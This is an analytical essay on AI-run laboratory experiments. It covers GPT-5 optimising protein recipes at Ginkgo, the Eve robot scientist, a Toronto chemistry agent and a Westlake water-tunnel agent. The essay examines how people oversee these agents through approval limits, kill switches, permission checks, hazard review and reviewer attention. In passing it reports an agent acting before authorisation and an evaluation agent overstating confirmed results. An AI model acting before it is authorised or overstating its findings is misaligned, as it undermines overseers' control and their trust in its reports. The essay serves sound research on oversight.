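| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | Reformulated stock solutions because repeats of the same recipe disagreed |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | Bought reagents that GPT-5 had suggested, for use in later rounds |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Switched to a different DNA template and improved the lysate, after the round |
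| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | Gave GPT-5 internet access, a computer, more data and a rival group's preprint; retested the best recipes, partly by hand |
| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | Kept much the same approach |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | Ranked designs with a scoring guide that human experts had written |

In round 0 GPT-5 had no results to learn from, so it relied on its training. It reported in its notebook entries that wells with the same recipe gave different yields. The standard deviation was sometimes more than 40 per cent of the mean. Ginkgo's staff diluted some stock solutions so that the dispenser could deliver them more accurately. They also replaced an ingredient that was forming solids, made the solution of the amino acid tyrosine more alkaline, and tested the new stocks by hand. The typical variation on a plate fell to 17 per cent. Without these changes, GPT-5 would have continued to learn partly from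 dispensing errors.

GPT-5 also requested reagents that were not on its list. It made so many requests that the staff told it to rank them, then bought what was commercially available, which excluded most of the enzymes. GPT-5 could therefore propose a wider search space, but people decided whether to widen it. GPT-5 used the new reagents sparingly in round 2 and more freely from round 3.

The largest improvement came in round 3, when the team changed many things at once. It introduced the new DNA template and lysate, and it gave GPT-5 data-analysis software, scientific papers from the internet and details of each run that the model had not been given before, such as dispensing errors and actual incubation times. The team also supplied the preprint describing the record to beat.

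The staff then grouped the best recipes by composition, picked cheap ones from different groups and tested them again in larger formats. Robots ran the 96-well plates, and people ran the 2-millilitre tubes by hand. The format matters because the reaction needs oxygen, and less of it gets into a small, deep well. The cheapest recipe yielded 3.04 grams per litre in the tubes and only 0.29 in the 384-well plates. The headline result was measured in the tubes, so it depended on manual work after GPT-5 had made its choice.

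Smith and colleagues describe human intervention as primarily limited to preparing, loading and unloading materials, but their list of contributions suggests that people did more. They credit eight people with preparing lysate, eight with loading materials or doing manual experiments, and six with monitoring the laboratory remotely, as well as those who wrote the protocols and the validation program. OpenAI says in its announcement that improving the protocol and handling reagents required human oversight.

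### How much of the gain belongs to GPT-5

Michael Jewett's group set the record that GPT-5 had to beat. In *Design-driven optimization of low-cost reagent formulations*, Olsen, Copeland and colleagues (2026) tested 1,231 recipes in about 175 hours of laboratory work. They used statistical designs, an active-learning program and their own knowledge of the chemistry, so their result also came from people and software working together.

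| | Olsen and colleagues | GPT-5 and Ginkgo |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost per gram | $698 | $422 |
| Protein per litre, in tubes | 2.39 g | 3.04 g |
| Reagent cost per gram, without lysate and DNA | $60 | $26 |
| Lysate, share of the mixture | 30% | 25% |
| DNA concentration | 8.7 nanomolar | 5 nanomolar |

The cost per gram fell by 40 per cent, partly because the yield rose by 27 per cent. The cost per gram is the cost of a litre of mixture divided by the grams of protein in it. Olsen's mixture costs $1,676 a litre, and the new one costs about $1,283, going by the figures in the table. The higher yield alone would have reduced the cost per gram to about $551, and the cheaper mixture alone would have reduced it to about $537, so the two contributed about equally.

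The mixture became roughly $390 cheaper per litre, mostly because it used less lysate and less DNA. Ginkgo's standard protocol fixed the amounts of both in every well, and the reagents that GPT-5 varied account for only about $65 of the saving. GPT-5 still deserves some credit, because it had to find a recipe that made plenty of protein with less of the expensive material. But the better lysate may have helped with that too. Smith and colleagues priced Ginkgo's lysate at Olsen's rate, so if it was more productive, their figures count the improvement as part of the new recipe and leave out any extra cost of preparing the lysate.

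The other complication is that the cheapest recipe contains the same ingredients as the one in Olsen's preprint, in different amounts, except that guanine replaces GMP, a more expensive building block of RNA. Olsen and colleagues had already reported that guanine and ribose could replace GMP. Buntz reports that Jewett told Nature the recipe was "broadly similar" to his own and that it was difficult to know how much his group's work had helped GPT-5.

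The rounds where less changed provide better evidence of GPT-5's contribution. In round 1, after seeing the results of round 0, GPT-5 found cheaper recipes with similar yields in less than a quarter as many attempts. The cleaner stock solutions may have helped, but the number of attempts cannot explain the improvement. Costs fell and yields rose again in round 4, when the team kept roughly the same set-up.

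GPT-5 had also proposed one of the main ideas in Olsen's recipe before it saw the preprint. It suggested replacing the expensive form of RNA's building blocks, which carries three phosphate groups, with a cheaper form that carries one. The suggestion was sensible but perhaps not original, because Olsen and colleagues list earlier published recipes that used the cheaper form, and GPT-5 may have been trained on them.

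Some of the other recipes depart further from Olsen's. One that costs $430 a gram includes the additives spermidine, adenosine and catalase. It yielded 0.72 grams per litre in the 384-well plates, nearly three times the 0.25 estimated for Olsen's. This recipe could be more useful to an automated laboratory than the headline recipe, since robots work with such plates. However, the result is uncertain because the standard deviation was 0.38 and Smith and colleagues estimated the figure for Olsen's recipe from a graph.

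The published comparison takes the figures for Olsen's recipe from Olsen's paper. A fair test would start by making both recipes on the same day, in the same tubes, with the same lysate and DNA, because yields can change a lot between laboratories. When Olsen and colleagues remade nine earlier recipes, one fell from a published 4.0 grams per litre to 1.0, and another rose from 0.7 to 1.1. In GPT-5's favour, Olsen's own recipe gave yields within about 9 per cent of each other at three sites, so a 27 per cent difference is larger than one would expect from a change of location alone.

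Such a test would show whether the new recipe is better, but not why. To find out why, the team would have to repeat the search four times with the same number of plates, once for each combination of old or new materials and with or without the preprint. A further search by a Bayesian optimiser that started from Olsen's recipe would show what a language model adds over an ordinary optimiser. The existing data may already contain a clue, because every plate carried a positive control. If the control's recipe stayed the same, its yield before and after the change of materials would show roughly how much the new DNA and lysate contributed.

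It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond this protein, which is unusually stable and easy to make. Smith and colleagues tried one of their recipes on twelve other proteins, of which six were visible by a standard gel test and nine by a more sensitive method. Olsen and colleagues had made more than 20 different proteins with theirs, including working antibodies. Everyone who wrote the GPT-5 paper is a current or former employee of OpenAI or Ginkgo, which funded it, and Ginkgo has a commercial interest in the method. A replication by Jewett's group or another academic laboratory would therefore be especially valuable. Jewett told Scientific American that the work was "a pretty big deal".

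### From Adam to Eve

Ross King, the computer scientist who leads the work at Chalmers, has been building robot scientists for more than two decades. In 2004, an early one competed with people at choosing experiments. Adam, which King's group presented in 2009, formed hypotheses about yeast and tested them with laboratory robots. King later built Eve to look for drugs.

Eve now uses language models as well. Wik (2026) announced the new system for Chalmers on 30 September 2026, in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*. Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026) had published the research in June, in *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, after a 2025 preprint. The system uses an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so Eve's difficulties with language tasks are not a good guide to what current models can do.

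### How Eve chose its questions

A logic program and a statistical model generated Eve's hypotheses. Brunnsåker and colleagues gave the logic program about 60,000 recorded facts about baker's yeast, such as which gene deletions make it resistant to a chemical. The program searched these facts for patterns that many strains share. A regression model then compared the patterns with measured levels of amino acids in 4,678 strains, each lacking one gene. This produced 1,933 possible hypotheses.

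For example, the software found that strains with poor resistance to lithium tended to contain less arginine, an amino acid. If a shortage of arginine makes yeast vulnerable to lithium, adding arginine should protect it, which an experiment could test. The correlation doesn't guarantee this result, since the missing gene could affect arginine levels and lithium resistance separately.

The researchers limited the tests to questions about how a nutrient changes the effect of a harmful substance. Within that limit, the software selected the hypothesis with the greatest statistical weight for each amino acid. It also chose another amino acid as a control, which the model predicted would make no difference.

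One GPT-4o agent then explained the hypothesis and wrote several versions of an experimental plan. A second agent picked the best version, considering safety and relevance to yeast. A person reviewed the chosen plan for safety before Eve ran any new experiment. A third agent converted the plan into a file for the machines, and software checked the file, triggering a new version up to three times if it failed.

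Robots prepared the plates, grew the yeast for 20 hours and processed the cells so that another instrument could measure the chemicals inside them. People still made stock solutions and reference samples, occasionally carried plates between machines and transferred files to computers that were not on a network.

### What Eve found

| Nutrient added | Harmful substance | Predicted resistance | Observed resistance |
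|---|---|---|---|
| Arginine | Caffeine | Lower | Lower |
| Glutamate | Spermine | Lower | Lower |
| Glutamate | Formic acid | Lower | Higher |
| Glutamine | Acetic acid | Higher | Lower |
| Lysine | Concentrated sucrose | Lower | Higher |
| Arginine | Lithium | Higher | No clear change |
| Proline | Lactic acid | Higher | No clear change |
| Aminoadipate | Formic acid | Higher | Higher |
| Proline | Formic acid | Lower | No clear change |

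Three of the nine predictions were right. Six experiments showed a clear effect, and in three of those the effect went in the predicted direction, as one would expect from guessing. Eve was more successful at finding interactions than at predicting their direction. The sample is far too small to show that the software predicts no better than chance, but it gives no reason to think that it does better.

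Some of the interactions appear to be new. Arginine made caffeine more harmful to the yeast, and the control amino acid had a smaller effect. Brunnsåker and colleagues think that arginine and caffeine both act on a protein complex called TORC1. Lysine protected the cells from concentrated sucrose, contrary to the prediction. With glutamate and spermine, growth changed as predicted, but glutamate inside the cells did not rise, so the proposed cause was missing. The researchers suspect that something the cells make from glutamate is responsible.

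In the test of glutamate against formic acid, glutamate improved resistance a little. Alanine, the control, was supposed to make no difference, but it almost cancelled the effect of the acid. Without the control, a reader might have credited glutamate with a special protective role.

Eve then used its own results to choose another question. A model identified chemicals in the cells that were associated with better growth under formic acid, and the highest-ranked one that the laboratory had in stock was aminoadipate. Adding it partly protected the yeast, by about 7 per cent per millimole per litre. Wik's headline about new discoveries fits this result best, because the system made a new prediction from its own data and then confirmed it. But the evidence is modest. Aminoadipate and formic acid are both highly toxic to yeast, and Brunnsåker and colleagues warn that this may distort the apparent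 effect when the two are combined.

The software's last hypothesis, that proline would weaken resistance to formic acid, needed no new experiment because Eve's database already held a test of that combination, in which proline had served as the control. The data did not support the hypothesis, so the system could give it lower priority. The searchable database stores Eve's hypotheses, plans and results, along with every question to the language model and every answer. An outside scientist can use these records to trace how a research question arose, which would be much harder if the language model had simply proposed it.

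Humans mainly checked for safety. Software handled the statistics and removed outlying measurements, and the researchers interpreted the results afterwards. Their paper doesn't describe anyone repeating the main findings by hand or in another laboratory. Repeating them would be a useful next step because the protective effect of aminoadipate only just passes the usual statistical test.

### Who chose the question

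| Decision | Ginkgo | Chalmers |
|---|---|---|
| Question | People chose it | Software chose it, from a type that people had selected |
| Search space | People's list of reagents, extended after GPT-5's requests | Facts in the databases and compounds in the laboratory |
| Next experiment | GPT-5 | Statistical ranking for the hypothesis, GPT-4o for the plan |
| Reading of the data | Software measured yield, GPT-5 looked for trends and people checked them | Software ran the statistics and people explained the biology |
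| Public claim | People | People |

Brunnsåker and colleagues write that the only intellectual input people need to supply is defining the system's scope and limitations. But the researchers settled a lot when they defined these, including that Eve would study yeast, which facts it would have and what form a hypothesis could take. Eve could choose arginine and caffeine from many possible pairs, but it could not reject all the pairs as uninteresting and study something else. King told Wik that human scientists remain essential for setting research priorities and interpreting the wider significance of results.

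GPT-5 could not choose its research question, but it could propose reagents that were not on its list. GPT-4o, the language model at Chalmers, had less freedom in this respect because it had to plan a test of whatever hypothesis it received. Brunnsåker and colleagues say that rule-based programs could have done some of GPT-4o's work, but they chose a language model partly because it was quicker to set up.

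The two arrangements also need different kinds of checking. A chemist can test GPT-5's claim by making the recipe and measuring the protein. Checking Eve's results takes more judgement, because a real change in growth may have a different cause from the one in the hypothesis. But Eve tested so few questions that a biologist could examine each one closely, which nobody could do for 28,000 recipes.

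### Who checks for biological hazards

At Chalmers, the person who reviewed each plan for safety had only a few to read. Brunnsåker and colleagues would eventually like agents to do this review by consulting chemical safety databases and checking plans against the laboratory's rules, but they say these methods are still being developed. Automating the review would save little time at Eve's present pace. It would be more tempting if Eve ran hundreds of experiments a week, but a mistake by the reviewing agent could then affect many more of them.

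Ginkgo controlled hazards mostly by limiting what GPT-5 could use. Its staff selected the harmless test protein, made the DNA, bought the reagents and wrote the robots' instructions. GPT-5 could only combine approved ingredients within set volumes. A chemistry group in Toronto likewise has a researcher approve limits before its agent begins. Ginkgo's validation program did not need to recognise a dangerous experiment, because the laboratory had few materials for one. Smith and colleagues' methods describe no separate biosecurity review of the designs.

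This protection depends on the task being narrow. In OpenAI's *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab*, GPT-5 made a procedure for copying DNA 79 times as efficient. Biologists use that procedure for many purposes, and a better version would also help someone with harmful aims. OpenAI acknowledges that a model able to improve laboratory protocols may have implications for biosecurity, and says it assesses and reduces such risks under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. That framework covers models and their safeguards, so a laboratory still needs someone to review each experiment a customer wants to run.

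The need is more pressing now that outsiders can order experiments. Ginkgo opened its Cloud Lab to researchers everywhere on 2 March 2026, with prices from $39 a run, according to Scientific American. Customers may bring their own goals and their own DNA, so checking only whether the robots can carry out a request would not be enough. The laboratory is well placed to check requests because it sees the materials and the steps together. The model's supplier may see only a text conversation, and the DNA supplier sees only a sequence.

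The technology site Stuff reports that rules for biological research do not account for experiments automated by AI, and that rules for AI do not specifically address its use in biology. In the United States, the Trump administration revoked a 2023 executive order on AI that included biosecurity provisions. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders for sequences from pathogens or toxins, but screening would not catch a dangerous procedure that uses DNA a laboratory already has.

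Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, argues in NPR's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026) that suitable regulation is achievable if governments prioritize it well before a disaster. Endy says the difficulty of mastering biology has kept many people from misusing it. Jason Kelly, Ginkgo's chief executive, looks forward to a time when everyday people can ask their own scientific questions. A laboratory that serves them will have to decide which questions its robots may test.

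## A chemistry agent in Toronto that works within limits a researcher approves

Ginkgo's staff limited GPT-5 mostly through what they stocked in the laboratory and how they programmed the robots. In a Toronto group's system, a researcher approves explicit limits in advance, and software checks every request against them. Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* with an agent that chose which samples to measure on a chemical analyser and interpreted the results.

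In the reaction, which was already known, two molecules of p-toluidine, a simple compound with a carbon ring and a nitrogen group, join through their nitrogen atoms to form a dye called 4,4'-dimethylazobenzene. The reaction needs an oxidant, and the wrong one can use up the p-toluidine without making much dye. The agent proposed testing six oxidants or oxidant mixtures in four amounts each, and experimental chemists reviewed the design. People then prepared the 24 reactions and four controls by hand in separate wells of a plastic plate, and stopped the reactions after 16 hours.

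The agent took over once the plate was in the analyser, which combines liquid chromatography with mass spectrometry. For each measurement, called an injection, the instrument pushes a tiny amount of liquid from one well through a column that slows some compounds more than others. As each compound leaves the column, one detector records how much light it absorbs at different wavelengths and another measures the mass of its molecules.

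### Who may do what

Before a campaign, the researcher describes the task and the agent drafts a set of limits: the goal, the quantity to measure, the instrument method, the volume per injection, the maximum number of injections and the wells it may use. The researcher approves or rejects the whole set. A separate switch allows the agent to act. Once the limits are approved and the switch is on, the agent can submit successive measurements without asking again.

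The agent never controls the analyser directly, because each request passes through three programs. The program that runs the agent checks that the switch is on, that nobody has triggered the emergency stop and that the request falls within the approved limits. The laboratory's database service then confirms that the sample exists and opens a record for the measurement. Finally, a program on the analyser's computer checks that the method is on its approved list, that the queue has room and that nobody else is using the instrument. If a check fails, the agent receives the reason and can correct its request. The agent cannot approve a campaign, exceed the budget, delete records or edit the log of its own actions.

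The researcher can turn the switch off at any time, cancel what the agent is doing, or trigger the emergency stop, which blocks new requests until a person releases it. An injection already under way continues in all three cases. This does little harm when the injection is a drop of dye solution, but a laboratory that heats reactive chemicals would also need an interlock that can halt the equipment itself. Liu and colleagues did not use the cancel button or the emergency stop during the campaign, so both remain untested in real operation.

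### The campaign

The agent made 11 single injections before the researcher approved the campaign. Over the whole exercise, it made 465 calls to its software tools. The checks rejected or deferred 12 of them, all in the first 52 minutes.

| Reason for the refusal | Requests |
|---|---|
| The researcher had not yet switched the agent on | 1 |
| The experiment already had a campaign | 2 |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 |
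| The agent kept repeating an identical request | 3 |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 |
| The queue was full | 1 |

Most of these refusals prevented congestion or waste. In the clearest case of a missing permission, the agent tried to run an injection before the switch was on. After the refusal, it posted the request in the project's chat for the researcher to consider.

The agent never requested an unapproved method, a forbidden well or a run that would exceed its budget, so no request was refused for those reasons. The campaign therefore shows that an agent can do useful work under such limits, but it gives little evidence of how well the checks would work against an agent that tried to exceed them. The group could find out cheaply by sending forbidden requests to the simulated analyser it built for later tests.

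The agent's longest stretch without a message from the researcher lasted 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which it submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposal for safety controls in self-driving laboratories, points out that traditional laboratory safety assumes people are present to judge and intervene. A stop button gives little protection when nobody is watching, so during those hours the laboratory depended mainly on the limits and checks that people had set up beforehand.

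The campaign used 20 injections, 16 on wells that the agent had not yet measured and four on repeats. By the end, all 28 wells had received at least one injection, and 26 had given usable data. The agent flagged the other two as probable sample-transfer failures. The researcher later asked it to try both again, but the software blocked the first retry because someone was operating the analyser directly, and the log contains no further attempt at the second.

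### The best oxidant, and how people checked it

Potassium permanganate made far more dye than anything else. The table gives the agent's estimate of the dye in each well, as a percentage of the best well. The columns show the amount of oxidant relative to p-toluidine.

| Oxidant | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potassium permanganate | 30 | 78 | 27 | 100 |
| Oxone | 5 | 8 | 8 | no data |
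| Bleach with the catalyst TEMPO | 3 | no data | 6 | 8 |
| Bleach with the catalyst TEMPOL | 2 | no data | 3 | 7 |
| Ammonium persulfate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hydrogen peroxide | 1 | none found | none found | none found |

One of the three gaps comes from a usable but poor-quality sample, which Liu and colleagues left out of this comparison. The best well reached about 30 per cent of the theoretical yield.

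The bleach mixtures used up nearly all the p-toluidine but made little dye, so a ranking by how much starting material disappeared would have been badly wrong. In a later test on the same data, the researchers instructed the agent to look for product rather than loss of starting material, which helped it avoid this mistake.

The agent identified the dye partly by its mass. In the weakest wells, it also found that the proportion of heavier molecules did not fit the dye, which has 14 carbon atoms. An impurity was emerging from the column at the same time as the dye, so the agent reported the amounts in those wells as upper bounds.

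Three organic chemists independently reviewed the identification and agreed with it. The researchers then measured the peaks again in the instrument maker's software and found the same best well and the same wide gap between permanganate and the rest. They also made the dye by another published method and ran it through the analyser, and it gave the same signals as the product in the wells. This match is stronger evidence of the dye's identity than the chemists' review, because it came from a new sample, while the chemists reviewed the data the agent had used. This check works only for a compound chemists can already make, which is a good reason to try out an agent on a known reaction.

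The best amount of permanganate is less certain. Successive doublings of the oxidant raised the yield from 30 to 78, lowered it to 27, then raised it to 100. The instrument maker's software gave similar figures, so the agent's reading of the peaks doesn't explain these swings. They could be real chemistry or a pipetting error, and one reaction per condition isn't enough to tell which. The choice of permanganate is safer, since its worst well contained more than three times as much dye as the best usable well of any other oxidant. But the estimated measurement uncertainty is about 13 per cent, so the top well's lead over the runner-up is fairly modest. Three repeats of each permanganate reaction would need only 12 wells and would probably show which amount is best.

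### Changing a limit after approval

About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for every well to be measured and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went into the campaign record without passing through the approval step. The agent could still choose the order and the repeats, but it could no longer skip wells. The campaign used exactly 20 injections, so the original limit would have been enough.

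The researcher was entitled to set a larger budget, and the change did no harm. But anyone able to write to the record could have changed the limits, and the software would have enforced the new ones in the same way. A later reader would also struggle to tell whether the change was a considered decision or a mistake.

Laboratories that test the safety of chemicals for regulators have had rules for this for decades. In its principles of good laboratory practice, the OECD (1998) distinguishes amendments, which are intended changes to a study plan, from deviations, which are unintended. The person in charge of the study must approve each amendment with a dated signature, and the justification stays with the plan. Computer records must show who changed an entry and why, without hiding the original. These rules don't cover an exploratory screen like Toronto's, but they would suit it well.

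In the Toronto system, an amendment request could show the old limit, the new one, the reason for the change and the number of injections already used. The agent would continue under the old limit until the researcher approved the new one, and the software would check the new limit as it had checked the first. The system would keep the old version and link each injection to the version in force at the time. The software would block every other way of changing the limits, including direct edits to the database. Recording which results the researcher had already seen would also help, because extending a search after a disappointing result is different from planning a longer one at the start.

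A simpler method is to replace the campaign, as Möller and colleagues did on another machine. Their agent was adjusting a mixture of ethanol and detergent so that droplets would meet a surface at a chosen angle. The search space allowed up to 60 per cent ethanol, but the equipment could reach only about 50 per cent. With the operator's approval, the agent opened a new campaign with the lower limit and carried over the 13 valid measurements. Later it detected that its program was recording each failed measurement as an angle of 180 degrees, a very poor result that steered the optimiser away from promising mixtures. The operator approved another new campaign, which started from the 18 valid measurements collected so far.

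If the Toronto researchers adopted this method, each new campaign should start from the number of injections already used. Otherwise an agent could get a new budget by opening another campaign. The current software guards against this by allowing only one campaign per experiment, a rule that led to two of the 12 refusals.

### How well did the agent choose?

Because the researcher wanted every well measured, the campaign couldn't show whether the agent was good at deciding what to measure. Liu and colleagues tested this afterwards with a simulated analyser, which returned the stored measurement for a well only when the agent selected it. The agent, based on Claude Opus 5, ran 23 campaigns with budgets from 1 to 28 injections. It never found the best well with one or two injections, found it in two campaigns out of three with four, and always found it with eight or more. It typically reached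 the best well at about the seventh injection.

In a random order, the best well is equally likely to come first, second or in any other position up to the 28th. Its average position is therefore

(1 + 2 + … + 28) / 28 = (28 + 1) / 2 = 14.5

The agent needed about half as many injections as a random search. But nobody would search this plate at random, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that random order is not a fair baseline for judging an informed strategy.

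A harder test is to compare the agent with a simple rule that measures one amount of every oxidant, then the other three amounts of whichever oxidant did best. If the rule starts with the largest amount, the best well is among the first six injections, at position 3.5 on average. If it starts with any other amount, permanganate leads after six injections and the best well comes seventh, eighth or ninth. The average over the four possible starts is (3.5 + 8 + 8 + 8) / 4, or about 6.9. Leaving aside repeats of failed samples, the rule does as well as the agent without using any knowledge of chemistry.

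The replay therefore gives no evidence that the agent was unusually skilled at choosing wells. The agent still did useful work, because it also had to convert raw signals into amounts of dye and spot failed samples, steps that the rule assumes are already done. A good rule is also easy to find after seeing the answers, so a fair comparison would fix the rules beforehand and use several new plates. Unlike the dye-mixing agent that Qin and colleagues tested, the Toronto agent knew the names of its ingredients and could draw on published chemistry. A replay with the names hidden would show how much it learned from the measurements.

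The size of the budget seems to have changed how the agent searched. Given 28 injections, it worked through the plate in order and reached the best well only on the 21st, despite instructions to minimise injections. Liu and colleagues tested that budget only once, so the effect needs confirming. If it is real, a researcher who approves a generous budget as a precaution may get a slower search. The approved goal should therefore state whether the researcher wants to find the best condition quickly or collect data on the whole plate.

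### One approval or many?

If every step had needed approval, the Toronto researcher would have received 13 requests during the longest quiet stretch, about one every 40 minutes for more than eight hours. The analyser would have stood idle while a request went unanswered. Thinking carefully about each experiment also takes time. Möller and colleagues cite a catalysis campaign in which people spent 34.7 hours reasoning about 160 experiments, or 13 minutes each. Approving someone else's choice of experiment should be quicker than making the choice, as those people did, but an approval given in two seconds probably involves little review.

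The best figures on reviewers' attention come from software development. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected a coding agent's commands. Once in each session, the organisers replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. In ordinary use, people reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans but only 3 per cent of its individual requests.

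Anthropic was making the case for its own product, an automatic check that replaces most approvals, and the testers were not working on their own projects. A chemist with scarce samples might pay more attention. People may also reject more plans because plans more often need changing. Still, the low detection rate is a serious problem for anyone who relies on step-by-step approval as the main safeguard. The automatic check caught 89 per cent of the same commands but, as the programmer Simon Willison notes, missed the other 11 per cent. Experienced users seem to move away from approving each step. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, they let the agent run without approvals in over 40 per cent of sessions, compared with about 20 per cent for new users, and they interrupt it somewhat more often.

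A laboratory can measure whether its reviewers actually check the proposals they approve. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends tracking how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. It also suggests adding some proposals that are wrong but harmless, and blocking them before they take effect. In Toronto, one such proposal might be to inject an empty well. If reviewers approve it, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the laboratory's policy allows.

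Approving a plan has its own weaknesses. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an assistant, built on a language model that is now old, for everyday tasks such as payments and travel bookings. Some could edit its plan, some could correct its steps, and some could do both or neither. Editing a plan that was already right sometimes lowered success, in one task from 89–95 per cent to 75–82 per cent. In another task, the plan was sound but the assistant tended to pick the wrong itinerary, and letting people correct its steps raised success from 3–6 per cent to 22–23 per cent. A researcher who approves only the plan would miss such an error. Möller and colleagues report a similar problem in the catalysis campaign, where only human inspection caught a language model's silent reasoning errors.

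The amount of approval required should depend on how serious a wrong action would be. A wasted injection in Toronto used some minutes of instrument time and a fraction of a microlitre of sample, and the agent could usually repeat it. Approving the campaign as a whole was sensible for such work, provided someone examined the results afterwards, as the chemists did. This would be harder to justify if the agent also prepared reactions, because the software checks whether a request is permitted and whether the instrument is free but cannot recognise a dangerous mixture. Liu and colleagues suggest adding a hazard assessment before the researcher approves the limits.

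Even then, some steps would deserve a separate decision, such as the first use of a new chemical, a larger batch or anything that nobody can undo. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists flagging irreversible actions and reviewing plans before execution as options for oversight. More steps may qualify at shared facilities, where approving a plan also commits other people's machine time. Researchers are more likely to consider each request carefully if such requests are rare. The Toronto campaign would have had two, one for the original limits and one for the larger budget.

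## Engineering tests run by software: a water tunnel and a compression-test robot

The Toronto agent chose which wells to measure after people had mixed the reactions. In some engineering laboratories, software also sets the conditions of each test, and the equipment can run the next test within minutes. At Westlake University in China, language-model agents used a water tunnel to study vibrating cylinders. Their published analysis contains several mistakes that a reader can find with a calculator. At Boston University, a robot ran more than 25,000 experiments on printed plastic structures, while people kept changing how it chose the experiments.

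### How flowing water makes a cylinder vibrate

Water flowing past a cylinder forms swirls called vortices, which break away from alternating sides. Each one pulls the cylinder slightly sideways. If they break away at a rate close to the cylinder's natural frequency, the rate at which it would swing by itself, the vibration can grow large enough to damage an underwater pipe or cable. The first cylinder's wake also pushes on a second cylinder downstream, which may vibrate strongly at flow speeds where a single cylinder would barely move.

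The vibration depends on several conditions at once, so engineers need many tests to map it. In *A robotic Intelligent Towing Tank for learning complex fluid-structure dynamics* (2019), researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) described an automated tank for this work. According to MIT News, it ran about 100,000 experiments in its first year. Olivucci and Rival, in *The search for the gust-wing interaction textbook* (2026), explain that the tank's software favoured conditions where its predictions were uncertain or the results were odd. The tank needed only a fraction of the tests that an evenly spaced grid would have required.

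Dixia Fan, who worked with the MIT tank, is one of the three researchers behind the Westlake tunnel. *Towards an AI Fluid Scientist* (Feng, Ye and Fan, 2025) describes two cylinders, each 30 millimetres across, one behind the other in the flow. A motor can move the front cylinder from side to side. Springs hold the rear one, which has a natural frequency of 0.6 Hz. A laser measures how far the rear cylinder moves, and another sensor measures the forces on it. A program sets the water speed, the position of the cylinders and the motion of the front one, then collects the data.

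### Two ways of supervising the tunnel

In the first mode, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposes hypotheses, plans experiments, interprets the results and drafts the manuscript. Experts judge its work after each step and tell it what to reconsider, so a human is in the loop for nearly everything except the individual tests.

In the second mode, a person reads five hypotheses and chooses one by entering its number. Agents based on another model, qwen-plus, then plan the tests, analyse the results and write the paper. One of these, the evaluation agent, decides whether the evidence is strong enough to stop testing. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that this agent is "overoptimistic" about whether a hypothesis has been confirmed. This is a serious weakness because a false success ends the search, as at A-Lab.

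The researchers say the first mode often gives better results. That is plausible, but their experiments don't show how much the experts' judgement contributed, because the two modes used different models and investigated different hypotheses.

The demonstration of the second mode is also hard to follow. The person chose the hypothesis that a particular combination of spacing and frequency would cause an abrupt change in the vibration. The agents reported a peak with the front cylinder moving at about 1.2 Hz and the cylinders 4.5 diameters apart, centre to centre. Feng and colleagues describe five rounds of 96, 36, 54, 32 and 96 tests, which add up to 314, but they give the total as 222. In their conclusion, they credit this result to the mode with expert supervision.

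### 122 tests out of more than 3,000

The most detailed results come from the first mode, in which researchers guided the agent with a series of questions. They first had it reproduce known results for a single cylinder, which took 42 tests. Then they asked what would happen with a fixed cylinder in front. The agent predicted less vibration, but 50 tests showed much more, and it abandoned its prediction. This is modest evidence that the measurements influenced its conclusions.

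The researchers then told the agent that it could also move the front cylinder. A full search would have needed more than 3,000 tests, but the agent planned 122, in four rounds.

| Round | Tests | What the agent wanted to know | What it reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Does moving the front cylinder near 0.6 Hz increase the rear one's vibration? | Strong suppression at 0.7 to 0.8 Hz instead |
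| 2 | 48 | How do speed, frequency and amplitude change the effect? | Up to 67.9% less vibration, at 0.8 Hz |
| 3 | 34 | Which frequency works best, and does spacing matter? | 74.0% less at 0.82 Hz, and 77.5% less with the cylinders closer together |
| 4 | 20 | Is 0.82 Hz best at other spacings too? What happens at speeds not yet tested? | The same best frequency at all three spacings |

Round 1 had no baseline test with the front cylinder held still, so nobody could tell how much of a change the cylinder's motion caused. The agent identified this gap itself and added baselines in round 2. That round had 45 tests, covering every combination of three speeds, five frequencies and three amplitudes, plus three baselines, one at each speed.

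This was an efficient way to find an interesting region. By round 3, the agent was testing frequencies 0.02 Hz apart where the effect was strongest, a spacing that would have been wasteful across the whole range.

### Checking the figures as a reviewing engineer would

The headline figure of 77.5 per cent comes from a spacing of 3.5 diameters, but the paper lists no baseline at that spacing. The baselines in round 2 were at a spacing of 4, and the earlier tests with a fixed front cylinder used spacings from 4 to 7. Feng and colleagues elsewhere define suppression relative to the baseline at spacing 4, so they may have used it here too.

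The rear cylinder's vibration changes with spacing even when the front one is still. In the earlier tests, it fell by about a quarter between spacings 4 and 7. If it keeps growing as the spacing drops below 4, the true suppression at 3.5 is somewhat higher than 77.5 per cent, and if it shrinks, the true suppression is lower. One test with the front cylinder still would show which is the case. At the pace of round 2, which took about six hours, that test would take less than eight minutes.

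The agent also proposed a law for how suppression depends on spacing. It claimed that suppression is proportional to the spacing raised to the power −0.5. Starting from the measured 74.0 per cent at spacing 4, this gives

suppression = 74.0 × √(4 / spacing)

| Spacing, in diameters | Reported suppression | Suppression predicted by the law |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 77.5% | 79.1% |
| 4 | 74.0% | 74.0% |
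| 5 | 71.2% | 66.2% |

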